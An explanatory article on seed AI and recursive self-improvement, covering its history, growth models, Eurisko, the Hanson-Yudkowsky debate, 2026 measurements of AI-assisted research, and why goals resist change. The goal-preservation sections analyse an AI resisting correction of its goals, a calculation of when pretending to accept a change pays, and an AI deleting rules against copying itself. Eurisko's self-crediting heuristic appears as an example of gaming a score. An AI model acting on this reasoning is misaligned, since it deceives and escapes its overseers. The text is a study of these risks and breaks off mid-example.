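# Seed AI: growing a self-improving system safely from a simple start

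## What a seed AI is

A seed AI is a program of modest ability designed to become highly intelligent largely by improving itself. It examines and changes its own design, then uses whatever ability it gains to make the next change. The idea belongs to research on general intelligence, the capacity to handle many kinds of problems rather than one task. It matters to AI safety because such a program might go from below human ability to far above it with little outside help, and its initial goals might then determine how it used its new ability.

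A seed AI is usually defined as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The definition comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book-length text is about how to build such a system so that it would benefit people and not harm them, a property Yudkowsky named Friendliness.

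An AI can understand itself to different degrees. At the lowest level described in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a system can rewrite code without changing the method the code follows. An optimizing compiler, which translates a programmer's code into fast machine instructions, does this without understanding anything. At the next level, a system understands what a piece of code is for, so it can recognise that two differently built lists do the same job. At a higher level, it can connect a measure of useful thinking, such as how quickly it recalls a relevant concept, to the algorithm responsible, and can then invent and test a replacement. At the highest level, it can connect a general notion of intelligence to its own thinking, and that thinking to its source code. Yudkowsky cautioned that a system at the upper levels may be able to invent new algorithms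 but still invent worse ones than its programmers would.

In the 2001 text, a seed AI can modify itself because it has full access to its own source code. Its ability to use that access depends on its maturity. An "infant" blindly mutates bits of code, while a mature system can alter any byte of memory it can see.

The third part, recursive self-improvement, means improvement that also raises the system's ability to make further improvements. Making a sorting program faster, for example, doesn't do this. Suppose its first version sorts a million records by inserting each one into its place among those already sorted, which takes about 250 billion comparisons on average. If someone replaces this method with merge sort, which sorts small batches and then merges them, the count drops to about 20 million. The program is now some ten thousand times more efficient, but it is no better at finding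 improvements. There is also little room for further improvement, since any method that works by comparing pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case.

The same routine could be part of a larger program that writes better code and sorts its list of candidate changes before testing them. A faster sort would then speed up the search for improvements, including improvements to the sort. This is recursive, but the effect is weak. If sorting took 5 percent of the running time, even an instantaneous sort would let the program try only about 5 percent more candidates a day, and faster sorting could add nothing more. A change to how the program generates or judges candidates is different, because the new version may find changes that the old one would never have proposed. Yudkowsky also allowed for the weak case, in which one improvement may let a system go back and improve a second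 component without that second round leading to a third.

### Where the idea came from

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, writes that computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since the field began. He quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one might program a child's mind instead of an adult's. Turing's "child machine" would then be taught as people are until it reached adult human intelligence. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that self-improvement was also among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name.

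Turing's child machine starts simple and grows over a long time, but it grows by being taught. In a 2014 passage quoted in Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the seed AI a variation on the child machine. It is a large variation, because a seed AI can change its architecture, the underlying design that does the learning, as well as what it has learned.

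The loop comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reproduces his 1965 argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

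Given the definition, the first steps of Good's argument are hard to fault. The last is weaker than his "unquestionably" suggests, because even if a machine can design a better successor, each further gain may be smaller and harder to achieve than the one before. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later called the return on such reinvested intelligence the key issue and observed that very little formal work had addressed it. Good's argument also covers only what might follow once a machine already surpasses everyone, and leaves open how anyone would build such a machine.

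Yudkowsky's "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001) joined the two ideas by having the machine start improving itself while it is still immature. *Creating Friendly AI* takes its theory of AI from that earlier text and refers readers to its opening part for the meaning of "seed AI". Precedents in working software included Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky's treatment differed in the scale of what he expected. In his default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent in a hard takeoff, a rise too fast for people to respond to, and then holds something close to absolute physical power. He told designers to plan for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, partly as an engineer's safety margin and partly because he thought a very rapid rise was the most likely outcome.

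### How a seed AI differs from its neighbours

Many programs learn without being seed AIs. In a February 2002 mailing-list exchange, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished two kinds of self-modification. The human brain changes its skills and knowledge while its low-level learning machinery stays fixed, whereas an imagined brain could add new neurotransmitters or rebuild its own neurons. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, replied that the first kind is "weak" self-improvement, or learning, and the second is "strong" self-improvement, in which the gains improve the improver itself. His example of a weak process is human culture, which still grows roughly exponentially because each discovery makes further discoveries easier, even though the brain stays the same. He conceded that human progress doesn't guarantee that a seed AI's early growth will be even exponential, because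 its improver starts out very weak.

A seed AI is harder to distinguish from an AI that people improve with the help of AI tools. The difference is where the improvements come from, and this could shift gradually from the people to the AI, with no definite point at which the AI becomes a seed AI. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper describes stages in this shift. At first, the programmer and the AI together achieve no more than a programmer with an ordinary compiler. Next, the AI improves a few of its own components, but this hardly speeds up the project. It then takes over a good part of the work, though almost all real progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. After that, its contributions are of the same kind as theirs, but not as good. An early version of the seed AI entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, contrasted seed AI with IBM's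 question-answering system Watson and Cycorp's knowledge base Cyc. People improved both by editing the source code, and neither program edited itself.

A seed AI also differs from a system that people build to a high level of ability by other means and that only later modifies its own code. According to the same entry, any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself, but the term applies only to a system built to do so from the start. The difference matters for safety because the makers of a seed AI can shape its goals while it is still weak, but must then hope that the goals last through every later redesign. A system that begins to modify itself when it is already very capable gives its makers no such period of weakness, though it may need fewer redesigns.

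Yudkowsky expected the first version of a seed AI to be primitive but not architecturally simple. It would have a full set of crude, cooperating parts that together make up "a complete but imbecilic mind". He denied that a seed AI was a way around the problem of general intelligence, because the method works only once the system has some intelligence to apply. *Creating Friendly AI* nevertheless includes among its cautious assumptions the possibility that a self-modifying system without general intelligence might begin an open-ended growth in complexity. This is compatible with his forecast because the assumption is a precaution in case the forecast is wrong.

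Definitions of seed AI sometimes also require that the system preserve its original goals. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry, for example, describes a system that understands and rewrites its own code while preserving those goals. It cites as a rigorous specification the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. The 2001 definition does not require goal preservation, and it is better without that requirement because whether goals survive repeated self-modification is a large part of what is in dispute, and a definition should not settle it.

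### Goals, plans and numbers

An AI's goal system is the part that represents what the AI is trying to achieve and ranks its options accordingly. Here, saying that a program "wants" something means only that it ranks its options by whether they lead to that thing. Yudkowsky gives the example of a commuter who opens her car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to do her job and earn money. Each of these is a subgoal, which she wants only because she expects it to serve a further goal. If the chain ends in her family's welfare, which she wants for its own sake, that is a supergoal. If she loses her keys, she takes the train instead of driving, but her supergoal stays the same.

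Each event in such a chain gets its value from the outcome it may lead to, multiplied by the probability that it will. In Yudkowsky's worked example, a goal has a desirability of 14.81 and an event has an 83 percent chance of bringing it about, so the event has a desirability of 12.29 (0.83 × 14.81). If the goal's desirability falls to 10.06, the event's automatically falls to 8.35. The system's actions depend on its beliefs as much as its goals, so a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

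A utility function states what is wanted in its most compact form: a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher meaning more preferred. An agent with a utility function U picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a. Let the commuter rate arriving on time at 10, arriving late at 4 and not arriving at 0. If driving gets her there on time nine days in ten and late on the tenth, it scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. A train that is on time seven days in ten, and late otherwise, scores 8.2, so she drives. Without her keys driving scores 0 and she takes the train. The three ratings never moved. Nor does the formula mention subgoals, which agrees with Yudkowsky's view of them as stored intermediate results that a mind with enough computing power could do without.

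Human goals are less orderly than this. Yudkowsky doubted that one could point to any single level of the human mind where the supergoals are, and a young AI might be nearly as untidy. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that self-improvement would lead sufficiently advanced systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If he is right, a utility function is a better description of what such a system will become than of its first version.

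### Content, acquisition and structure

*Creating Friendly AI* divides the safety problem into content, acquisition and structure. One of its hard cases is a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it with full understanding. Getting an AI to judge that case correctly is a problem of content. Getting it to learn how to judge such cases, for instance from the programmers' answers and reasons, is a problem of acquisition. Whether the AI wants to learn this is a problem of structure.

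Yudkowsky thought that drawing up ethical rules for a machine, which is where most people who worry about machine ethics start, was worse than useless on its own. Programmers will almost certainly make mistakes, and a system that can learn what they meant can correct a bad rule, while a list of rules can't correct itself. He did adopt a working answer to what the rules should say, based on respect for each individual's own choices, but treated it as a small part of the design.

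Yudkowsky judged acquisition probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but he considered structure the problem peculiar to Friendly AI. Any system intelligent enough to be dangerous must already be very good at learning, so it will have the skill needed to learn human values, but nothing guarantees that it will use the skill for that. Yudkowsky points out that if someone replaced a seed AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, the AI would restore the fast one once it noticed, reinventing it if necessary. It would do so whether or not it was Friendly, because fast sorting serves nearly any goal. Concern for people lacks this general usefulness, so a system without it would have no reason to reinvent it.

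The division is not entirely clean, because the seed has to contain some content. A system that learns values from people must be able to tell a lesson from a slip of the tongue, a prejudice or a lie, and that already takes a judgement about values. Yudkowsky conceded this, writing that an AI with a good architecture might learn even from a teacher working on gut instinct, but that the process could go wrong in several obvious ways unless the AI began with strong ideas about what to absorb and what to leave alone. The hope is that a small and imperfect amount of initial content will be enough.

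The first question about such a system is whether it can grow at all. Critics call the belief that an AI could learn and improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy", and Hall reported in 2007 that attempts to build such a system had failed consistently for half a century. The second question is whether people can ensure that its goals are the right ones, which was already the concern behind Good's proviso about docility. In a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that humanity's future might one day depend on the initial conditions people create, and gave the goal architecture of a seed AI as an example.

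## Whether a small system can improve itself into a capable one

The case for growth from a small start rests on three premises: the system can improve itself, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the gains do not run out early. Ordinary software can already improve itself a little, so the argument depends on the other two premises. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If someone runs it on its own source code, it might become 20 percent faster on the first pass and 3 percent faster on the second, and after a few more passes it would stop improving.

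The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If the thesis is true at every level, and some AI can design a slightly better one, then superintelligence follows by induction after enough generations. Proportionality matters because a system can keep improving forever without passing a fixed limit. For example, a system that starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, never reaches 2.

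### Growth as an equation

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Let I be the system's ability, and suppose that the rate of improvement depends on ability raised to some power:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{r}$$

The constant c sets the pace at the start, and r is the strength of the feedback. If I starts at 1, the solution is

$$I(t) = \left[1 + (1-r)\,c\,t\right]^{1/(1-r)} \ \ (r \neq 1), \qquad I(t) = e^{ct} \ \ (r = 1).$$

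With c = 0.1 a year, ability grows as follows:

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When r is 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second takes 11.7. When r is 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. When r is 1.5, the first three doublings take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years, and infinitely many occur before year 20. Yet the three curves stay within a factor of two of one another for the first ten years, so early growth is poor evidence about r.

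No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the last entry means only that the model must fail before year 20. The equation leaves out the programmers, who according to Yudkowsky do nearly all the work at first. It also leaves out computing power, data and the time experiments take, and a shortage of any of these could delay even a very clever system. It treats ability as a single number, although intelligence has no natural unit. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one, so a claim about r means little until someone defines what I measures.

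The least realistic assumption is probably that r stays constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same feedback but lets its strength change as the system grows. In one example, a system needs two processes and AI can speed up only one. If each accounts for half the computation, cutting that one to zero only halves the total, and progress stops until something improves the other. The result is a "growth spurt", which accelerates for a while and then stalls.

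### Eurisko

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, came closest of the early programs to testing these premises. His previous program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and found less of interest as it moved away from the concepts those rules suited. Eurisko could also revise its heuristics. It stored each one as a record with separate entries for when to apply it, what to do and how much it was worth. One heuristic could therefore change an entry in another and save the changed version as a new heuristic. If the new one led to good results, Eurisko raised its worth and used it more.

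Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a national tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller, and won in 1981 and 1982. Yudkowsky credited the two programs with "significant and unprecedented results", though he called the results controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

But Eurisko never kept growing without Lenat, who steered it and threw out its poor results. It also could not always tell a good heuristic from a bad one. One heuristic reached a very high worth by adding its own name to the discoverers of concepts that other heuristics had found. Eurisko therefore supports the idea that a program can usefully change its own methods, but gives little evidence that such changes compound.

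Nobody has established exactly why Eurisko stalled. One explanation is that it revised its heuristics but not the machinery that ran and scored them. That would fit a stage in Yudkowsky's 2002 account of self-improvement, in which a system searches among possible changes, but each further step needs exponentially more computing power and the system can find only limited kinds of change. Another explanation is that Eurisko knew too little about the world, and in his next project, Cyc, Lenat tried to supply everyday knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky complained that the field had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis when it could have reused the parts that worked. He guessed that closed source code and a very complicated design had put people off. Since almost nobody built on it, Eurisko is a single trial on the hardware of its day, and its failure to take off is weak evidence about what a better-equipped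 system would do.

### How much a seed must contain

Yudkowsky did not think a cleverer rule-rewriter would be enough. He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple process from which all intelligence would follow. In his theory, a mind is a system of specialised parts on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The parts depend on one another much as the organs of a body do, and a person whose heart is removed stops functioning rather than just slowing down.

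Interdependence also makes such a system hard to reach through small, unplanned steps. Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five independent genes, each present in 20 percent of a population. Only one animal in 3,125 would have all five. Evolution gets around this by adding parts one at a time, each of which has to be useful when it arrives. A human designer can plan ahead and put crude versions of all the parts in place together, which is why Yudkowsky's seed is primitive but complete.

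Yudkowsky wanted the system to include, among other parts, a sense for code similar to sight. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter with no visual cortex, working one pixel at a time. An AI that could perceive the structure of a program directly might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence.

A weak AI can understand only small pieces of a complicated system, so Yudkowsky expected it to begin with minor components and simple performance measures supplied by the programmers. Later it might find many improvements but still need the programmers to make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. It could keep growing without them only if the improvements it made at one level enabled it to see enough new ones to reach the next. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where the size of the first matters less than the spacing of the rest. He admitted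 that no one knew at what point a system could continue without the programmers, or how fast it would progress after that.

No one knows how small a workable seed can be. Yudkowsky points out that about 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a human being, though a newborn needs years of experience to become a competent adult. Yampolskiy notes that if the minimum is very small, a brute-force search through possible programs might find a working seed.

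Later developments went against part of Yudkowsky's view. Large language models gained broad abilities by training fairly uniform networks on enormous amounts of text, without anyone designing their concepts or habits of thought by hand. This approach is closer to the single general method he distrusted than to his carefully planned set of parts. His view that intelligence has to come before self-improvement has held up better, since the systems that now help to improve AI were broadly competent first.

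### One system or thousands of contributors

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a seed with all the necessary parts could find enough improvements by itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped to make better tools, but the resulting bursts of growth usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and sustained enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

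Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a single AI should succeed where UberTool would not.

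Yudkowsky answered that the two cases differ in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this, together with the way early advantages build on themselves, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He called Engelbart's loop only weak self-improvement, because the team's brains stayed the same. In Yampolskiy's summary of the wider theory, one improvement can lead to another that benefits the first, and an occasional insight can greatly increase the system's ability to find more. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

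The Engelbart case shows that a tight loop between tools can achieve little while people remain its slowest part. It cannot show what would happen without people in the loop, because no such loop had existed. Thousands of small insights also don't require thousands of people. A system running in many copies might supply them itself, although the copies may share the same blind spots. The economic side of Hanson's argument is harder to answer. According to Yampolskiy, Hall made a similar point: a young AI would do better to sell useful work and buy hardware than to try to outdo a company like Intel at improving it.

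### Limits on self-improvement

Even if one system could find the insights, it might reach a limit on how far it can improve. Yampolskiy's survey starts with physical limits, since the speed of light and quantum noise restrict computation. Performance on some problems also has a ceiling. Programmers have solved checkers completely, so no amount of further intelligence could play it better, and no program can solve certain other problems. These limits don't do much to answer whether a small system can become a capable one because, as Yampolskiy concedes, they are probably so far above the present level that a system approaching them would still look superintelligent to people.

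Matt Mahoney proved a limit on the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program, which is the length of its shortest description and not a measure of how well it performs. He considered a program that writes its successor, which writes the next, and so on, and showed that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because anyone can reproduce the nth version from the first one and the number n, and writing down n takes about log₂ n binary digits. A million generations therefore add only about 20 bits. A short program can still be very capable if it searches or calculates for long enough. The argument also assumes a closed system, and a seed AI that reads books or runs experiments takes in information from outside.

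Yampolskiy also offers a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. This proof uses "can" to include whatever a program will be able to do after it changes itself. In that sense, a child who will one day learn calculus can already do it, and a seed AI is a program that can do a great deal given enough time.

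The obstacles that arise as the system improves itself are more worrying. Small bugs that do no immediate harm may build up over many versions until the system misjudges its successors or breaks down. Its complexity may also grow faster than its understanding, until it no longer fully understands itself as it once did. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

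The most serious difficulty is recognising an improvement. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, it is unclear which is more intelligent. A system that wants a more intelligent successor must also test for abilities it does not have itself, a problem Yampolskiy considered unsolved. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program has a property such as high intelligence. A system can still test a particular successor on particular tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, later did. But a test measures only how well the successor does on that test, and a high score can be misleading, as it was in Eurisko when a heuristic gained a high rating by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

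### The feedback loop in late 2026

Recursive self-improvement was purely theoretical when Yampolskiy wrote in 2015. It now has a partial counterpart inside AI companies, but the starting point is a very large trained model rather than a small handwritten program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the change in stages. Its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. Next came coding agents that could write entire files, and agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the final stage, in which agents would build and train new models.

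In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. The share of work at AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent by August. Claude either collaborated with people or led in more than 90 percent of the work. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

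Hanson argued in the 2008 debate that progress would come from a great many contributions. It still does, but copies of one company's models now make a large share of them. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic is one of several companies pursuing recursive self-improvement, so no single system is without competitors.

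The share of work that an AI leads does not measure how much faster the work goes. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. Staff surveys are no more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report by Anthropic, cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from them. It also warns that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

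According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it, so review has become the slowest step. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process left unimproved limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues try to determine whether the whole loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level, so the quantity in the growth equation has a definite unit. The counterpart of r is an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates by itself only if this elasticity is above 1 while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. In older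 industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, it has been well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find. AI adds a second path, since better algorithms make better models, which help find better algorithms.

By their rough estimate, efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a given proportional increase in effort produces about the same proportional increase in efficiency. They put the gain from tripling efficiency at about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must make research about three times as productive, a gain of about 15 percent per point.

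The best available figure is below this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is about 9 percent per point. At the threshold, the same 16 points would have raised productivity roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers human tasks, which are only part of what research needs.

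The 9 percent return is an average over 16 points, so it would not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the return over that stretch would be about 17 percent, above the 15 percent threshold. One estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent with everything else unchanged. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration is reasonable, but the gap between the return and the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

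Their main calculation leaves out money. A company can sell what its models do and spend the proceeds on chips and data, much as Hall advised, which strengthens the feedback. Shortages of power, capital or computing capacity for experiments would weaken it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence for a forecast, because in the growth model even the curve with r = 0.5 keeps rising and is hard to tell from the others in the early years.

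If the loop passes the threshold, it may do so only for some kinds of work. AI helps most on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making training code faster. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, but they allow that a narrow system might discover, for instance, a much more efficient way of learning. An acceleration that began in training code could then spread to abilities that no one had been measuring.

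## Why the first goals are expected to persist

A seed AI that grew into a very capable system would have rewritten itself many times on the way, and any of those rewrites could in principle have changed its goals. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a mature system would normally refuse such a change, and Omohundro later made a similar case for almost all advanced AI systems. The argument runs as follows:

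1. The system chooses among possible changes to itself by predicting their results and ranking those results by the goals it has now.
2. It can predict that a successor, the next version of itself, will act on whatever goals the successor has.
3. A successor with different goals would usually do less for the present goals than a successor that shares them.
4. The system therefore usually rejects a change to its goals, whoever proposes it.

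A system can protect its goals without being attached to them or afraid of change. Omohundro called goal protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but do so to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. Similarly, keeping its goals helps a system achieve them, almost whatever they are. Bostrom considered this in a sense more fundamental than survival for a program that can copy itself exactly, since a copy with the same goals can carry on the work.

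### Three supergoals

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to remove G3. The AI predicts that if it stops them, its later self will pursue all three supergoals and the future will fulfil all three. If it lets them go ahead, it predicts that its later self will pursue only G1 and G2, and the future will fulfil only those two. The AI therefore refuses the change. The altered AI would fulfil both of its own supergoals, but the current AI decides by the three it has now.

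The example treats the three supergoals as equally important, assumes that the AI achieves whatever it pursues, and ignores what the programmers might do if the AI refuses. Yudkowsky noted an exception: an AI that wants to grow might rationally change its goals if someone would otherwise destroy it. Suppose that refusing to give up G3 brings a probability p of destruction, and that a destroyed AI fulfils nothing. Refusing is then worth 3(1 − p) and accepting is worth 2, so the AI accepts once p is above one third. But threats are a poor way to correct an AI. Yudkowsky added that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it. If the AI can pretend to accept while keeping G3, and is destroyed if caught, cheating is worth more than 2 whenever the chance of success is above two thirds.

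Subgoals do not cause this problem, because the AI loses nothing by dropping one that no longer serves its supergoals, as when the commuter lost her keys and took the train. Even before the AI learns that a subgoal has failed, it can see that it should drop the subgoal if that happens. An AI that is certain of its supergoals will therefore accept correction about its subgoals but not about the supergoals themselves. Yudkowsky proposed making the supergoals uncertain too, so that the AI would treat the programmers' corrections as information about them.

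The argument does not depend on what the goals are. An AI that wants to benefit people will reject harmful goals because it expects them to lead to harmful actions. An AI that has misunderstood its programmers will defend the resulting goals just as firmly. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined conversations, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. He protests that this isn't what he meant by love and asks it to revise its goals. The AI replies that a revision would greatly reduce the chance of filling the universe with copies of him. It understands his protest, but its goals give it no reason to care what he meant.

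Goal preservation is an advantage only if the programmers get the goals right before the system can foresee and resist a correction. Yudkowsky expected this kind of reasoning in mature AIs. A young AI might not see that a correction conflicts with its current goals, which would give the programmers some time to find their mistakes.

Bostrom listed several situations in which even a mature agent might change its final goals, his term for supergoals:

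- Others can see its goals, and different ones would make it a more trusted partner. It might, for example, adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will make deals with it.
- Others care what its goals are, and it has a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- One of its final goals is about its own goals, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than it is worth, because the situations where it would matter hardly ever arise.

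In each case the agent changes its goals because the change serves its present goals, so these cases are exceptions to the third premise but not to the first. They do little to help programmers correct a mistaken goal unless the system already has a reason to care about the programmers' approval.

### Why imposed restrictions would not last

If a system may defend a bad goal, a programmer could, as a precaution, leave the goal alone and add code that blocks dangerous actions whatever the goals recommend. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have restrictions of this sort. In the stories, the restrictions are so fundamental to a robot's brain that removing one would make the brain unstable, an idea Yudkowsky called "a pipe dream".

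His reason was that a self-modifying AI works from a description of itself at each redesign, and may accidentally lose any feature the description leaves out. If the description includes a feature but the AI can find no use for it, the AI may delete it as dead code. To last, a feature therefore needs a justification under the AI's current goals. At first the justification may be only that the programmers think the feature is a good idea, but later the AI or its programmers have to supply the actual reasons.

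Suppose a seed AI's only goal is to prove theorems, and its programmers add a rule against copying itself to other computers. The rule conflicts with the goal, because more computers would prove more theorems. A young AI obeys because it can't do anything else. A mature AI redesigning that part of its code considers what the rule is for, finds that it reduces the number of theorems, and leaves it out. The programmers could add a second rule against removing the first, but the AI can drop that rule for the same reason. Yudkowsky expected programmers to keep adding rules to protect other rules, and eventually to fear every gain in the AI's understanding because it might expose a flaw in the defences.

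He used false beliefs to make the same point. Special code can make a young AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. Once the AI can examine its beliefs and how it formed them, it will find the anomaly and correct it.

Yudkowsky thought a safeguard would last if the AI would eventually have adopted it anyway, as it would a faster sorting algorithm. Programmers may install one before the AI can understand the reason for it, provided the reason is genuine. Unlike the theorem-prover, an AI that wants to avoid harming people would have such a reason, since it could see that it is new and untested and that any such AI needs safeguards.

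The argument is strongest for restrictions in code that the system can inspect and replace. A restriction that never conflicts with the system's goals might survive because removing it isn't worth the trouble, but it would not prevent much. The argument is weaker for barriers outside the system, such as people who control its hardware, because the system cannot remove them just by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky assumed that these barriers would fail, as a margin of safety. That is a sensible way to design an AI, but it does not show that every outside barrier would fail.

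Like the restrictions, the goals are only lines of code. They are expected to last when restrictions do not because the system uses its goals to judge every feature, including the goals themselves. Whether the goals pass depends on how the system judges them.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the informal argument and looked for cases where it fails. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy (the rule for selecting actions) or the utility function it will use next. It can make any change it chooses. Real systems have less freedom, so a proof that an agent will not misuse unlimited freedom also covers them.

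The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and gives less weight to later steps. It ranks its options by

$$V = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} u_k\right],$$

where u_k is the utility k steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

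Everitt and colleagues defined three agents that apply this formula differently:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if its present policy would always choose them, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts the actions that its altered self would really choose.

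Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose that good play earns an average of 0.5 a step. After the replacement every move is equally good by the new function, so suppose that the agent then plays carelessly and earns 0.1 a step by the old one. With γ = 0.9, the three agents value their options as follows:

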